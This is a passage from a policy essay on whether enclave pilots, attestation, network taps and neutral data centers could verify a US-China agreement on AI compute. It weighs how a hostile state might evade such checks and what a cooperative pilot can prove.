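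Evidence that more engineering is needed also comes from people who aren't proposing programs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, reviews 20 mechanisms that could monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI chips, and finds that the mechanisms in policy proposals "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective". A few successful pilots do little to change that assessment, since each tested one arrangement at a small scale.

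### Treaty proposals that start from other evidence

Some of the most demanding proposals rely little on successful enclave tests. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties would not trust one another, and it is based on tracking AI chips. Inspectors can count chips and track where they go without first accepting a report signed by one of the chips, but they would still need a way to check how the owners use them.

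The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, also calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification. The board judges that current techniques for understanding the inside of an AI model are inadequate for proving the model's properties to another party. The brief is about the prospects for developing a verification system, and its argument for computing power depends little on OpenMined's pilot.

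*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets a higher standard for the verification system itself. It argues that rules between the United States and China might need verification that withstands deliberate evasion, especially if the rules also covered military AI and cheating could bring a strategic advantage. Broad measurements, such as the total computing used to train a model or the share of computing spent on training, would not be enough to rule out secret development. The pilots did not measure even these quantities for a data center.

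The most recent joint work by American and Chinese specialists, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is also restrained. They published it through the Safe AI Forum five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They group the options into verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity". They expect that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and companies. In their abstract, they do not claim that any trial has settled the matter.

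### What happens to the caveats

The table compares the four analyses that say most about whether verification technology is ready.

| Analysis | Demonstration cited | Wording on readiness | Adversary considered | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | None in the executive summary | "No" today for rules on data centers, "Yes" after five years of serious effort | A state that runs its own data centers | Both states must inspect and monitor the hardware |
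| Harack, April 2026 | OpenMined's 2024 pilot | "already possible" and "at scale today" | None where the pilot comes up; great powers later | Current enclaves may not protect state secrets |
| Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 | None for secure audits or treaties | Secure audit methods "known to be possible" | Parties to an agreement, on hardware assumed to be trusted | Trusted hardware and successful implementation |
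| IFP, 2026 | No completed pilot as proof | Technologies not yet "mature" | Companies and states with a motive to tamper | A mock contest cannot match a state's attackers |

Caveats are most easily lost in the short descriptions that many people read instead of the full text. The line under the title of Harack's article says credible AI governance is possible without "states or firms" having to expose their secrets. In the article itself, Harack distinguishes sharply between the two and doubts that existing enclaves could protect a state. The one-line description of Martin and Kelly (2026), *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, on the legal website Just Security, says AI development can be constrained in ways that "can be verified, reported, and independently audited". It does not specify whether the auditor would be dealing with a cooperative company or a rival government.

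Later accounts can also restore a missing caveat. OpenMined later acknowledged that the 2024 pilot had used public assets, which corrects the impression left by the pilot's own summary. In the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today" and that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. That is close to IFP's view and much more cautious than Lawfare's wording.

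Agreement among these analyses is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because their authors overlap, and a claim that appears in three reports may reflect the judgment of only one group. Aaron Scher worked on both the Oxford report and the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sören Mindermann was a lead writer of the Singapore agenda and an author of the US-Chinese paper. Miles Brundage, another author of the Oxford report, belongs to AVERI, which took part in the Google trials. OpenMined's announcement of those trials thanks Brundage and a "Ben Harrack", presumably Harack, for helping to guide its software over the years. Such overlap is normal in a field of about 50 people and is no sign of bad faith.

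## The case that pilots are stepping stones

A pilot can bring a treaty closer without proving that the treaty's checks would stop a cheat. Most people who build verification tools defend pilots on this ground. Two governments could hardly create the software, working habits and shared facilities for verification in the weeks after signing an agreement, so someone has to start early with whoever is willing. There is little to build on so far. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton estimated that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on the technology, and that total spending on verification research for international coordination is below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield engineering firm that would gain from more funding, and admits to "talking our own book".

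### Tools and procedures

OpenMined has been developing PySyft since 2017 and has run pilots with partners including Twitter, Microsoft, Reddit and the US Census Bureau. It lists practical problems that came up in this work and that academic research had mostly overlooked: how two organizations can connect their servers without opening new holes in their firewalls, what happens if they update the software at different times, and how one organization can write a program to run on another's private files without seeing them. American and Chinese agencies would face the same problems, probably in a worse form, and making the chip resistant to every attack would not solve them.

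The best evidence for this argument is that OpenMined partly solved a problem it had found earlier. In 2024, the outside researcher could see the model's architecture, and by 2026 OpenMined had a tool for blacking out sensitive code. The procedure had also become more exact about who controls what. According to Trask and colleagues, the party that sets up the enclave gets one special power, to switch it off, and the two sides agree beforehand who will receive the result. Rules like these would matter in a treaty because a state that disliked where an inspection was heading might want to end it.

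Other groups can reuse the parts. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes how the policy group Pour Demain combined Tinfoil's product with an open-source library from the UK institute. This lets an auditor record and alter the activity inside a model as it runs, which is much deeper access than asking it questions. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38%, far above the 5% or less that OpenMined cites for ordinary use of the H100.

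Sceptics can answer that these tools make the process easier for partners who want to agree, and that even for them the slowest part, legal agreements and code review, has not become noticeably faster. The simple padlock that participants requested after the first pilot is still a long-term goal. Rival states would also each have to review code on the assumption that the other's intelligence service had hidden a trap in it, and 28 minutes on a friendly call is no guide to how long that search would take.

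But hostile reviewers would still need a format for submitting code, a log of who approved what, and a rule for settling disputes. They could also do much of the work in advance. If engineers build the enclave's software so that anyone can recreate it exactly from the source code, each state can rebuild it and compare measurements. One honest rebuilder could then expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. Harack and colleagues want open projects to develop such infrastructure, with cash rewards for people who find flaws, so that states could adopt tools that outsiders had already examined for years. The tooling argument therefore holds up well if its supporters claim only that early tooling would shorten the work that follows a political decision.

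### Private AI services as a foundation

Gloria Z starts from existing products. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that run inside confidential virtual machines, so that the company can prove it can't read its users' messages. A user's app checks the server's attestation before sending anything. To make the check meaningful, the company publishes its software releases in a public log or lets outsiders audit the source code.

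A treaty auditor could request the same attestation that the app requests, without reading anyone's messages. The company could then add treaty rules to the attested software. For example, the software might run only approved models, pass every request through a safety filter, and record its computing use in a log that nobody can secretly edit. The auditor would review this code and confirm that the company's machines were running it. Governments would then be adding "a verification checklist on top of existing infrastructure" instead of having to force companies to adopt an expensive new system.

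Companies also have their own reasons to solve some of the problems that a treaty verifier would face. They need enclaves large enough for the best models, and they need outsiders to trust software that contains trade secrets. They also pay for audits. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it stressed the danger of settings that affect how a program behaves but are missing from its measurement, a gap that a state could also exploit. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights. The signature would also help Anthropic detect an insider who had tampered with the model.

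Gloria Z also raises the main difficulty, that a company gains little by making its service "robust to extreme adversaries". The customers of a private chatbot worry about a curious employee or a data breach. Once they feel safe, more protection adds cost and may slow the service down. Existing checks can also weaken when staff neglect updates, fail to revoke compromised keys, or replace a real check with one that does nothing. Gloria Z would look for this complacency first if planning an attack.

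Better security would not close a related gap. A treaty verifier needs both attestation of individual machines and evidence that no machines have been left out, but customers pay only for the attestation. The user of a private chatbot wants to know that one conversation is private and has no reason to ask what the other GPUs in the building are doing.

Supporters can reply that governments are customers too. Harack suggests that countries that import AI could demand services that prove they cannot retain any data. A government worried about foreign spies might pay for much stronger hardware than a chatbot user needs. Open chip designs are also spreading, and some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. These designs make it easier for outsiders to check that a security component has no back door. Government demand could fund better protection for secrets, but it would do less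 to prevent false records, because a customer rarely fears that the cloud company is hiding a training run. Commercial demand therefore gives good reason to expect that attestation will become common, but much less reason to think it could withstand a state.

### Whether laboratories are getting used to outside checks

The argument from norms is that pilots get people used to outside checks. A laboratory's lawyers and security staff are more likely to approve an outside check in a crisis if they have approved one before. Verification would also be less alarming to a company whose engineers had seen an evaluator's code run beside their model without harm.

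Some evidence suggests that pilots are serving as stepping stones. Participants used public stand-ins for secrets in the 2024 trial and real secrets in the 2026 trial. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering teams for taking the unfamiliar system seriously. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the trial as part of a policy of not relying "on internal testing alone". Milton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have expressed interest in verification.

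So far, the practice has grown mainly by adding participants. The 2026 trials brought in new ones, but OpenMined mentions no second trial in which Anthropic used one of its own models. Expressing interest also commits a company to much less than letting an outsider run secret tests on its product.

A bigger problem is that these laboratories accepted checks they could have refused. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes each party's power to approve or deny every computation as a central feature of the 2024 pilot. Google chose to take part, kept some of its code hidden with AVERI's consent, and did not have to publish a score. An inspection under a treaty is useful largely because the inspected party can't refuse it without consequences. No Chinese company or agency took part in the OpenMined or Google trials, so the trials also provide no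 evidence on whether rivals would become more comfortable with each other.

Harack and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they don't expect an agreement to start at full strength. A neutral third party could carry out the first inspections, with the two states gradually taking over. Each state could hand over sealed, encrypted declarations and open them only after a long delay, which the states would shorten as trust grew. The states could also exempt a few sensitive sites at first and reduce the number later. A voluntary pilot would fit before these stages.

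This path is plausible, but somebody would still have to persuade both governments to tighten the rules at each stage. No laboratory has yet moved from a voluntary enclave test to a binding one. Milton wants Britain to host joint experiments for governments and companies, with international ones in 2027, partly modelled on US-Soviet nuclear monitoring tests. If rival states took part, those experiments would be much better evidence about norms than another trial among friendly parties.

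### Harack's neutral data center

Harack argues that different secrets need different protection. He thinks current confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started" with commercial models, and that the world can begin there while engineers build something stronger for state secrets. The stronger system is the Oxford report's scheme of commitments and a neutral data center. For example, suppose China trains a model and has agreed to show the United States that the training data contained no material from a forbidden list.

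Before training starts, inspectors from both countries compare the chips and cables in the Chinese data center with an agreed plan. They install cameras, power meters and other sensors that can detect someone opening a machine but don't reveal what it is computing. The chips may also have to answer cryptographic challenges every few seconds, so that disconnecting a chip to alter it would leave a gap in the record. Because AI chips often fail, a gap would not prove cheating, but it would justify a closer look. The two sides also set up a digital perimeter that data should not be able to cross without the American side noticing.

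During training, the hardware produces a commitment to each piece of code and data. A common way to make one is

c = H(x ‖ r)

where x is the data, r is a secret random number and H is a hash function. The United States receives c immediately. It can't work out x, and the random number prevents it from testing guesses. China can't later find different data that give the same c. It is therefore tied to the real data before it knows which tests the United States will run.

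If network equipment makes the commitments instead of the AI chips, it records the traffic entering and leaving each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. The traffic inside a pod is probably too heavy to record. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of a related approach on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses network taps to copy the traffic on cables, then checks the declared work by recomputation.

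The design can also include a lock that gives China a reason to cooperate. The hardware encrypts the finished model with two keys, one from each country. China has paid for the training but can't use the model until the United States releases its key, which it does once the checks are complete.

The checks take place in the neutral data center, ideally in a third country. Nothing goes in or out unless both sides agree. Each side may reserve the right to wipe every memory chip if someone attacks the building. China delivers the code and data in encrypted form, together with the random numbers. Machines recompute the commitments and compare them with the ones the United States already holds. If they match, an enclave runs the American tests. Both sides have approved the test program, but part of it stays secret, because if China knew the tests, it could prepare data that passed them while breaking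 the rule. Only the results leave the building, and the machines erase everything else.

If the automated tests are inconclusive, the two states could let a human expert examine some of the material and report only a single yes or no. The expert would remember the material, so they might have to accept years of restrictions on work or travel.

Harack and colleagues think a crash program could cover a few important data centers in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. They also say nobody yet knows whether such a secure facility is possible, and call this "a major crux for the future of AI verification". The method also may not work for AI systems that use the internet while they run, because an outside connection gives data a way in and out.

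The table compares the design with the nearest pilots.

| Part of the design | Nearest pilot | What the pilot left out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inspection and monitoring of the prover's data center | None of the enclave trials | All of it |
| Commitments from the chips | The Cambridge prototype, which signed hashes of a model, test code and questions | Training, GPUs and an operator with a motive to cheat |
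| Commitments from network equipment | Amodo's rack, still in development | Equipment that two rival states have both checked |
| A building that neither side controls alone | OpenMined's 2024 trial, on a machine that Microsoft held | Joint guards, a neutral country and inspection of the machine |
| Joint approval of code, with secret tests | The 2026 trials with Google | Access to all the code, and reviewers who expect sabotage |
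| Release of the results only, then deletion | OpenMined's 2024 trial and the Google trials | Any attempt to smuggle data out |

The pilots have tested conditions like those in the neutral data center much more than those in the prover's. In the 2024 pilot, neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the machine, and the two had to agree on a program before either released its files. Two states would do roughly the same in the neutral data center. Harack and colleagues write that confidential computing is strictly necessary only in the neutral data center, because network equipment could produce the commitments in the prover's. No pilot has involved a hostile owner, but part of this design is meant to prevent a hostile owner from having sole control of the machine.

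The weak point in the argument from graded use is that Harack ranks uses by how much damage a leaked secret would do, while a treaty verifier must also consider how much the prover would gain by lying. The two can differ widely. A leak of an ordinary commercial model might cost its owner some revenue, but a state that falsely declared a large training run as ordinary commercial work could gain a strategic lead. Harack could reply that states should begin with agreements where both the secrets and the gains from cheating are small, such as proving which version of a civilian model a company offers to the public. That would be a sensible start, but it would be a much less demanding test than verifying an agreement to slow down AI development.

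### Two ways up the ladder

Amodo describes its field as advancing step by step on two axes, robustness and precision. Robustness can be understood as how hard a check is to fool, and precision as how specific a claim it can confirm. Amodo's examples range from the claim that certain chips run only finished models, to the claim that they run one particular model, to the claim that a training run follows agreed code and data.

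Making verification more precise need not make it more robust, or vice versa. The enclave pilots are very precise, since a hash identifies an exact file, but nobody has shown that they are robust against a state. Power meters may distinguish training from ordinary use but can't identify the model. They may still be harder for an operator to deceive, because they measure the chips from outside. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that attestations from inside an adversary's data center are probably insufficient on their own, and that outside measurement should be more robust against some kinds of manipulation. Even after years of improvements to enclaves, verifying a state's compliance could still require sensors, taps and inspectors.

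Enclaves might still be worth keeping as one layer among several. Harack and colleagues give a simple calculation for two independent checks. If a cheat has probability p₁ of defeating one and p₂ of defeating the other, the probability of defeating both is

p = p₁ × p₂

If a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating the other, the chance of beating both is only 1%, provided the two checks fail independently. If every cheat who can beat the stronger check can also beat the weaker one, perhaps by bribing the same guard, the chance stays at 5% and the weaker check adds nothing. An enclave and a power meter fail for different technical reasons, which helps, but both would be in a building that the prover runs.

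Some of the enclave work would also carry over if the technology changed. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which all of a data center's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway. The auditor picks packets at random, and the prover must show that each one belongs to the record it committed to earlier. An enclave then reruns the computation to check the declaration. The evidence comes from the network, but the two sides still need a protected place to examine it, and OpenMined's procedures for approving code would be useful there.

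The early steps probably lead to a neutral data center, where two parties bring their secrets to a machine that neither controls alone, but much less clearly to a trustworthy record of what happens in the prover's own buildings. Amodo's rack is closer to that second problem than the OpenMined trials are. Milton has proposed that the UK institute test the rack by trying to disguise training as the ordinary use of a finished model.

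## The case that pilots create false confidence

A state could do much more to hardware it owned than disguise a training run, which is the test Milton proposes. In the enclave pilots, the operator did not tamper with the machine, everyone trusted the chip vendor, all the parties knew which computation they were examining, and the organizers wanted the pilots to succeed. Critics argue that a hostile state could change all of these conditions, so a pilot that holds them fixed may leave officials more confident than they should be.

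### Years alone with the chips

In the cloud pilots, the company that held the machine had no reason to open it. A state under a treaty might hold thousands of identical chips for years, so it could take some apart in a government laboratory, ruin them and try again on others. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya points out that a state could also practise in secret on a replica of the verification system. It would then attack the real system only with methods that had worked on the replica, and the verifier would never see the failed attempts.

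Researchers with physical access to the machines have already broken current enclaves from AMD and Intel. Both companies responded to the latest such work on 28 October 2025. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for its enclave. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type fall outside what it aims to prevent.

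These responses are reasonable for a product sold to cloud customers, but a treaty verifier needs a promise of protection against such attacks. A vendor that leaves an attack out of its threat model is declining to make that promise, though it is not admitting that every such attack will work.

Nvidia promises somewhat more. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the company's confidential mode should withstand "basic physical attacks" but does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks". A state's laboratories could presumably carry out the sophisticated kind. Nvidia's GPU also relies on an AMD or Intel processor to protect data in the machine's main memory. OpenMined's 2024 pilot and AVERI's 2026 test therefore each depended on a company that does not claim to protect against such attacks.

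Vendors sometimes fix flaws they haven't promised to fix, but customers can't count on it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access. AMD classed the flaw as outside the threat model but still began issuing updates on 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defense.

In *AViD Workshop 2026*, the research organization FAR.AI judges internal attestations "likely to be insufficient on their own" against a state. It also sees a need for enclosures around the hardware that would prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them.

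Supporters reply that a treaty doesn't need tamper-proof chips, which would have to resist a state's laboratories indefinitely. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware instead, and compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard of assurance. Such hardware only has to show that someone has interfered with it, so a cheating state would have to break into every machine it used without leaving a trace. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also puts physical security first. It suggests adding several layers of defense, mathematical proofs of how the software behaves under attack, and routine audits modeled on US federal security standards.

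Tamper-evident hardware is useful only if an inspector eventually looks at it. Cankaya doubts that seals and similar devices could give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, and therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the site. None of the enclave pilots gave the verifier any such means of watching the site.

### Who vouches for the vendor

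An Nvidia GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an operator cannot load an altered version. But Nvidia could still sign one, either by choice or under pressure from a government.

Suppose a reciprocal treaty requires American data centers to attest to China that they are not training a forbidden model. Washington could press the American company that certifies the chips' keys to certify one that belonged to no genuine chip, and that key could then be used to sign a false report of compliance. A Chinese inspector who checked every signature correctly would find nothing wrong. A rival government that thinks this is possible has reason to distrust the reports, even without evidence that a vendor has ever done it.

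All the pilots' participants accepted the vendors' certificates, so a dishonest vendor could have produced the same successful results. Gloria Z argues that unless outsiders can audit the hardware, enclaves have "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors".

One response is to use open designs for the component that anchors a chip's security, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which engineers from both countries could study. The engineers would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers altered a chip during manufacture without adding parts or changing its layout, which made the alteration nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which reduce reliance on the vendor's keys by deriving a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its silicon. They would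 make it harder for a vendor to vouch for chips that don't exist, but they wouldn't reveal a flaw that the vendor had built into real ones.

Another response is to add separate hardware to monitor each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would act as "a trusted third party" between states and could also enforce rules if they wanted it to. In the version Ansari describes, a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of small security circuits spread across a chip, but if it failed, the whole check would fail. Ansari also found no published work on how much it would slow the chip.

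### A system without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible for two rival states to trust the same chip, and wants researchers to give the attempt much lower priority. States are unlikely to believe that commercial vendors could resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Cankaya adds that specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A treaty system should therefore have "no need for mutually trusted chips". Each state would rely on processors it had made itself, and the system would compare the processors' results.

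In this design, the verifier installs a network tap in the prover's data center. The tap is meant to hash the traffic and send out only the hashes, but the prover has to consider that it might also leak secrets. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, gives the prover an exact copy of everything the tap sends. The prover calculates the hashes independently and compares them. Before the signal leaves the building, the prover's equipment converts it from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the prover has not altered the hashes. Both states must be able to inspect the splitters, but these contain no logic that could be used to cheat.

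Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an isolated facility, where each state's equipment reruns the computation. A fast AI chip can do the heavy computation even if nobody trusts it, because a simple device that the verifier trusts gives it the inputs but not the answer the prover declared. A chip rigged to fake a match would therefore not have the answer to copy. No result leaves the facility unless both states' devices agree.

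Cankaya doesn't expect the system to stop every attack. It has to deter a state that wants to cheat in secret, and it does so when

p × C > G

where p is the probability of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. If exposure would cost a state ten times what it stood to gain, any detection probability above 10% would be enough. But if the gain were a lasting lead in AI, C might be smaller than G, and then even certain detection would not deter. A state could also dismiss a mismatch as a malfunction. Cankaya says both sides would need an agreed procedure for telling error from malice, but leaves its details open.

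Cankaya's proposal challenges the pilots more deeply than a flaw in any particular enclave would. Harack and colleagues rely on confidential computing in the neutral data center, the part of their design that the pilots most resemble. If Cankaya is right, rival states would not depend on a shared enclave even there, and the pilots' most useful contribution would be their procedures for agreeing on code. The proposal has had little testing, though. Cankaya calls it a working draft, invites experts to find its mistakes and knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic in the way the taps require. The taps also monitor only the data centers where the verifier has installed them.

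### Computing that nobody declared

Even if every attestation is genuine, the verifier knows only about the computations that produced one. In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs at 10^15 operations a second each, the hidden 1% runs at 10^17 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in 100 days the total is

10^17 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations.

On about day 116, it passes 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025).

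Gloria Z calls this calculation very rough, and the result depends heavily on where the treaty sets its limit. At the same rate, the hidden work would take more than three years to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. In a data center ten times as large, it would reach that level in 116 days.

By the same calculation, keeping a hidden run in the smaller data center below 10^24 operations for a year would require inspectors to notice if about 0.3% of its capacity went missing. The required accuracy may also rise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI development methods would weaken their agreement, and if developers learn to get more from each operation, a smaller hidden share becomes useful.

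None of the enclave pilots provides evidence about this problem. Google's test of Gemini could have produced the same valid report whether the GPUs in the next rack were idle or training a secret model. Confidential mode can even make accounting harder. Ansari describes counters in Nvidia's H100 that already track operations and memory use, which engineers might adapt for governance. But according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia turns off its performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing.

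Verifiers could instead look for signs of training from outside the program, but Ansari finds the same gap between willing and hostile operators with this method. Software that monitors power, network traffic and processor use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, 95% may be too low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of both forbidden and innocent jobs. It would flag 95 forbidden jobs and 495 innocent ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for power readings alone.

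Supporters would answer that checks can be combined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An operator who hid 1% of a data center's work would have to make its power use, network traffic and staff testimony all fit the false declaration. The human layers could also expose a warehouse of unregistered chips, which no instrument in a declared data center would detect. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, though Baker and colleagues warn that their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved in the cheating and how loyal those people are.

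Inspectors would also have to detect a prohibited run early. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that if a system finds the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the finding comes too late to serve as a warning. In the example with 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would have less than four months to detect the run.

### What each side wants from a test

The organizers of a pilot sensibly choose a model that fits the hardware, a cloud service that supports it, and partners who will help if something goes wrong. If the first attempt fails, they can fix the fault and try again until they have a successful run to publish. A cheating state could look for a weakness just as persistently, and it would need to find only one.

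A successful pilot can then seem to prove more than it does. Ansari gives the top readiness rating to mechanisms with working prototypes or products, so a trial among partners could raise a mechanism's rating without any test against an attacker. Ansari avoids this problem when rating software that recognizes AI training, which is "currently deployable" where operators cooperate but gets a lower rating where they may try to evade it. Harack's remark in Lawfare about applying the OpenMined approach at scale corresponds to the rating for cooperative operators.

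Cankaya, Daley and Gloria Z do not explicitly say that pilots create "false confidence". Gloria Z comes closest in warning of "verification complacency", but that warning is about companies that let their checks decay. There is also little sign so far that pilots have misled specialists. IFP, FAR.AI and Baker and colleagues all describe the technology as unfinished. The risk of false confidence is probably greater for officials who hear that a pilot succeeded but not that its operator had no reason to cheat.

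A hostile verifier would also behave differently from the evaluators in the pilots. AVERI wanted a fair test of Gemini, while a rival's intelligence service would want to learn everything else it could. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, suggests that a series of summary attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine this data with satellite images and hiring records, and reanalyze it years later with better AI.

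Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from such secrets, and writes that whether they can do so against a state "remains conjecture". This remark is about protecting secrets, not about whether monitoring would catch a cheat. But in Daley's account the two problems make each other worse. A state that fears leaks will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less sure of compliance and more likely to demand intrusive access.

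Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating every imaginable attack as proof that verification is hopeless. Daley expects some objections to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that well-resourced states will try hard to evade its checks, but still advises against letting "perfect be the enemy of good", because several incomplete mechanisms could together form an effective system. Daley proposes testing systems against attackers under threat models agreed in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and a stated margin of uncertainty. Governments would then have evidence about how serious an objection is and how much weight a successful demonstration deserves.

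### Which repairs exist

Gloria Z's view that most of the security flaws are fixable is plausible, but engineers have made much more progress on some repairs than on others.

| What a hostile state could exploit | Proposed repair | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Tamper-evident enclosures, guards and cameras | Research on detecting tampering through the hardware's physical properties | An enclosure for AI servers that both states have tested |
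| Influence over a vendor | Open designs for security hardware | OpenTitan and Caliptra; open designs in some commercial products | Vetted open designs in leading AI chips, and a way to check finished chips against them |
| Undeclared computing | Taps, sensors, recomputation and human sources | Commercial taps, Amodo's pilot rack and early work on power sensors | Evidence that the layers together could catch a hidden share of 1% or less |
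| Tests designed to succeed | Tests against attackers under agreed rules | Independent red-team tests of a few pilots | A public test against attackers with a state's resources |

Tamper-proof server enclosures are far behind, though much depends on them. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues listed them among the things engineers still had to design and manufacture, and in May 2026 FAR.AI still described a need for them. Open security designs have reached the market in Chromebooks, but introducing them in leading AI chips is much harder, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open challenge. Network taps are the most mature part. Cankaya notes that the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt. But Deutsche Börse wanted accurate records of its own network, so the taps did not have to withstand a hostile owner.

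Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both the security features in chips and the devices attached to them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Fixes that need new chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Requiring such meters is practical now because a few companies dominate advanced chipmaking, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last long enough. Cankaya wants a system that technicians could add to existing data centers within weeks or months, and therefore avoids any design that depends on new AI chips.

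## What a success with a willing operator can prove

Until engineers finish those repairs, negotiators will have to judge verification partly by the pilots. To decide how much a success like OpenMined's should count, they need to separate two claims. Let F be the claim that engineers can make the mechanism work at all. Let H be the claim that the mechanism would catch a determined state that was trying to cheat. A mechanism that doesn't work can't catch anyone, so H requires F, and

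P(H) = P(F) × P(H given F)

A success with a willing operator raises P(F), the chance that a mechanism works among partners. It doesn't change P(H given F), the chance that a mechanism that works among partners would also work against a state, because a mechanism that nobody attacks will run just as smoothly whether or not a state could defeat it.

### How far a success can move the estimate

The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Suppose P(H given F) is 0.4. Suppose also that a pilot succeeds with probability 0.95 if F is true, which allows for some bad luck, and with probability 0.10 if F is false, because a demonstration can appear to work when it has a fault that nobody noticed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

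P(F given success) = 0.95 × P(F) / [0.95 × P(F) + 0.10 × (1 − P(F))]

Someone who began with P(F) at 0.5 should raise it to about 0.90 after a success. Since H is P(F) times 0.4, H rises from 20% to about 36%, a large change for one experiment. Someone who began with P(F) at 0.95 because the technology is already on sale should raise it to 0.99, and H rises only from 38% to about 40%.

| P(F) before the pilot | P(H) before | P(H) after a success | P(H) after a failure |
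|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 36% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 40% | 21% |

P(F) cannot exceed 1, so successful pilots alone can never raise H above 40%. For the person who began at 0.5, a second independent success would raise H from 36% to 39.6%, and a third would add less than half a percentage point.

A failure would be more informative, at least to someone who already expected the pilot to work. Failure here means that the engineers couldn't get the mechanism working after a serious effort. With P(F) at 0.95, a failure would lower the probability of H from 38% to 21%, because a mechanism that breaks down when everyone is helping has little chance against an operator who is trying to break it. The same person would put the chance of a failure at only about 9%.

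The right starting value depends on what F covers. NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* explains that the company introduced confidential computing with its Hopper chips and kept it in the later Blackwell generation, so a value near 0.95 is reasonable for the claim that a GPU can run a model in an enclave and attest to it. Trask and colleagues took a similar view before their pilot, writing that the open question was "not one of technical feasibility". They tested whether two organizations could agree on a joint computation, and a value of 0.5 was defensible for that question in 2024. The pilot was therefore quite good evidence about cooperation but added little about the chips. A treaty would need both, so supporters are right that the pilot produced relevant evidence.

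Supporters can also object that if pilots attract money and engineers, the mechanism could improve enough to raise P(H given F) from 0.4 to 0.6 or higher. This is plausible and is the best reason to keep running pilots. But the pilot would then lead to better verification later without being evidence that today's mechanism is good, and the improved mechanism would still need its own test.

The calculation gives no basis for choosing the 0.4, so it doesn't favor pessimists either. A critic who thinks the right figure is 0.05 and a supporter who thinks it is 0.8 both need evidence about what attackers can do.

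### Severe tests

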